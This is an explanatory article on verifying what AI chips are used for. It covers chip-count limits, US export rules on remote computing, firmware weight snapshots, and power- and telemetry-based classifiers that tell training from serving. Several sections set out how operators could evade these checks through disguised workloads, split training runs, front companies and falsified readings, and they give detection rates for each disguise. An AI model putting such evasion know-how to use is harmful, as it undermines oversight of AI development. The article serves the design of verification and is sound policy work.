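The 40 percent assumption is realistic, but a firm upper bound has to assume 100 percent and the fastest number format suitable for training. These chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the upper bound for the month is about 5 × 10^25.

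Such a bound is most useful for small sites. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Even at full speed on 8-bit numbers, the Johor company's 800 chips would need about two years for such a run, so a chip count would rule one out for the past year. A site with 100,000 chips could finish the run in six days, so a count there would rule out very little. The bound also fails if the owner has chips the verifier does not know about, or if a customer combines chips from several data centers.

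### What the law requires now

American rules now depend on facts that counting chips cannot establish. For example, exporters must list remote users to sell H200s to China. In its *General Policy and Processing Guidance*, archived in 2004, BIS had already told exporters of high-performance computers to identify remote users, their locations and whether they would have full or limited computing access. Users with full access might have to sign an addendum to the safeguard plan. BIS could ask the same of large cloud customers.

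In May 2025, BIS warned that exporters could need a license to supply chips to a foreign data center. The warning applied if the exporter knew both that the data center would use the chips to train AI models for companies based in China or another embargoed country and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few exporters will know that much about a data center's customers.

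The November 2026 rule is easier to verify because it depends mainly on how much computing a data center supplies to companies with a Chinese parent, an amount that contracts and bills record. But BIS had long held that the export rules did not cover remote computing, so a company could argue in court that BIS lacks the authority to regulate such services. The Remote Access Security Act would settle this by giving BIS explicit authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

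All these rules rely heavily on cloud companies to find out who their customers are. A cloud company can ask for a customer's registration, owners and payment details, but a new shell company will have no record to find. A 1998 Defense Department study, quoted by the U.S. House Select Committee (1999) that investigated technology transfers to China, described the same weakness in the screening of computer buyers. Officials assumed that a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it.

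A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that catching this depends on each company's ability to recognize training on its own chips.

### Checking saved snapshots against a training record

Shavit's proposal goes furthest, because it would let a verifier check how a particular model was trained. It works as follows:

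1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each chip usually holds only some of them. The firmware saves a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the weights.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives the verifier hashes of this record.
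3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. The owner loads the full record onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few short segments of the training to test whether the record is genuine and could have produced the snapshots.
5. Programs on the cluster check the record against the rules, such as a limit on total operations or a ban on certain training data.

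The random timing prevents the owner from loading an innocent model just before each snapshot.

Inspectors would need to check few chips to catch a large training run. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips exceeds an agreed limit by 10^25 operations in 30 days. This takes about 3,900 chips running at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every 10 days on average, about 95 percent of them will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has almost a 4 percent chance of containing evidence, so inspectors have to check just over 60 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of finding some. Shavit's table gives 771 chips a year, and about 24,300 for a smaller run the size of GPT-3.

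The harder problem is proving that the training record is genuine. Repeating the same training gives slightly different weights because of hardware noise, so the verifier has to accept approximate matches, and a forged record could pass as one. Researchers had already fooled an earlier method of this kind when Shavit wrote, and he left the design of a secure and efficient test as an open problem.

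The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit therefore expected that some chips would have to be exempt at first, and their owners could use them for hidden training. Many chips that companies had already bought lacked the necessary security features.

### Recognizing training from power use

A less ambitious approach is to find out only whether chips are training a model or serving users. Serving users requires a forward pass, in which data moves through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, and then an update of the weights. These extra steps change how the chip uses power and memory.

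Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, every second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then designed 20 families of disguises and tested the classifier on each family after excluding it from the training data. It detected fewer than 90 percent of cases in five of the families, and its accuracy on the hardest workloads was between 43 and 87 percent.

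The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training. The classifier would flag about 99 of those and about 300 other jobs, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct. The classifier is better suited to choosing jobs for a closer look than to proving a violation.

An owner who controls the software could also send false readings, so these results depend on chips with tamper-proof counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

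The researchers also tested four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. Their improved detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth combined decoy serving with a method that trains only a small number of added weights, and the detector caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The researchers had already seen this disguise when they wrote the rule, so a new disguise might evade it more often.

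Putting a probe on every server would mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

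The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It went undetected in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing.

The main weakness is that all the power data were simulated. Data center operators also have an innocent reason to smooth out these power swings, which can cause problems for the electricity grid, so a site with large batteries might hide its training unintentionally. Other computing work with a similar power pattern would also set off the detector.

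Disguising a training run slows it down, which limits how much training can be done in secret even when detection fails. If a disguise cuts training speed by 28 to 69 percent, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example can secretly perform only about 3 to 7 × 10^24 operations in a month, compared with 10^25 if they train openly. A verifier could combine a chip count with a detector to get a tighter limit on secret training than the count alone provides.

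*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns, however, that the distinction between training and serving may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from computing done while they answer. The two are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training looks like serving users.

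### Combining several methods

Because each method can fail, *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features in the chips. Two use separate devices that the verifier attaches, such as network taps, which record the traffic between chips, and power sensors. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs and interviews with staff.

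Network traffic helps distinguish training from serving users because the chips in a large training run have to exchange updates constantly, while a data center can serve users with small groups of chips that exchange little data with other groups. A verifier could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a trusted cluster and compare the results with the recorded traffic.

If three independent layers of verification each miss 30 percent of violations, together they miss less than 3 percent. But the sensors at declared sites would all miss a secret data center. Whistleblowers are valuable here because they may know about an undeclared site.

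The methods differ in how much cooperation they need and in what they reveal.

| Method | Needed from the owner | Needed from the chip | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard plan | Logs, programs and lists of users | Nothing special | Customers, code and data |
| Saved snapshots | Full training records and chips for inspection | Secure firmware that saves snapshots | Only hashes and test results, if the trusted cluster is secure |
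| Built-in readings | Permission to collect them | Tamper-proof counters | How busy the chips are and what type of work they do |
| Current probe | Access to the servers | Nothing special | Type of work, and possibly details of the model |
| Facility power meter | Access to the power supply | Nothing special | The site's overall pattern of activity |
| Network tap | Access to the cables | Nothing special | Traffic patterns, and the data itself if unprotected |

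The current probe carries a risk because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, attackers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. But their detector worked almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a verifier could install a much slower probe, which would probably reveal less.

Proposals made in 2026 to pace AI development would also require verifying what chips are used for. A company that agreed to delay training a stronger model would have to show that it had not secretly started. Such companies might accept more intrusive checks than a foreign chip buyer would, because each would want its competitors checked too.

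### Matching computing to customers

To enforce the current export rules, BIS needs customer records more than a way to detect AI training. The November 2026 rule counts computing for almost any purpose, and none of the power measurements can identify the customer or show whether the recommender exemption applies.

BIS could instead compare the computing a data center bills for with the computing its chips perform. The Johor company's 800 chips provide 576,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose it bills customers for 400,000 of them, but the chips' own readings show that they were busy 95 percent of the time, or about 547,000 chip-hours. The 147,000 unbilled chip-hours are equivalent to about 200 chips running all month. The company may have used them itself, but it should be able to show that. An officer could find the gap without seeing anyone's model or data.

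This comparison would not expose a Chinese company that rented the chips through a front company and paid its bills. To find such a company, BIS would have to trace who owns the customer and where its money comes from, as it does with suspicious buyers of the chips themselves.
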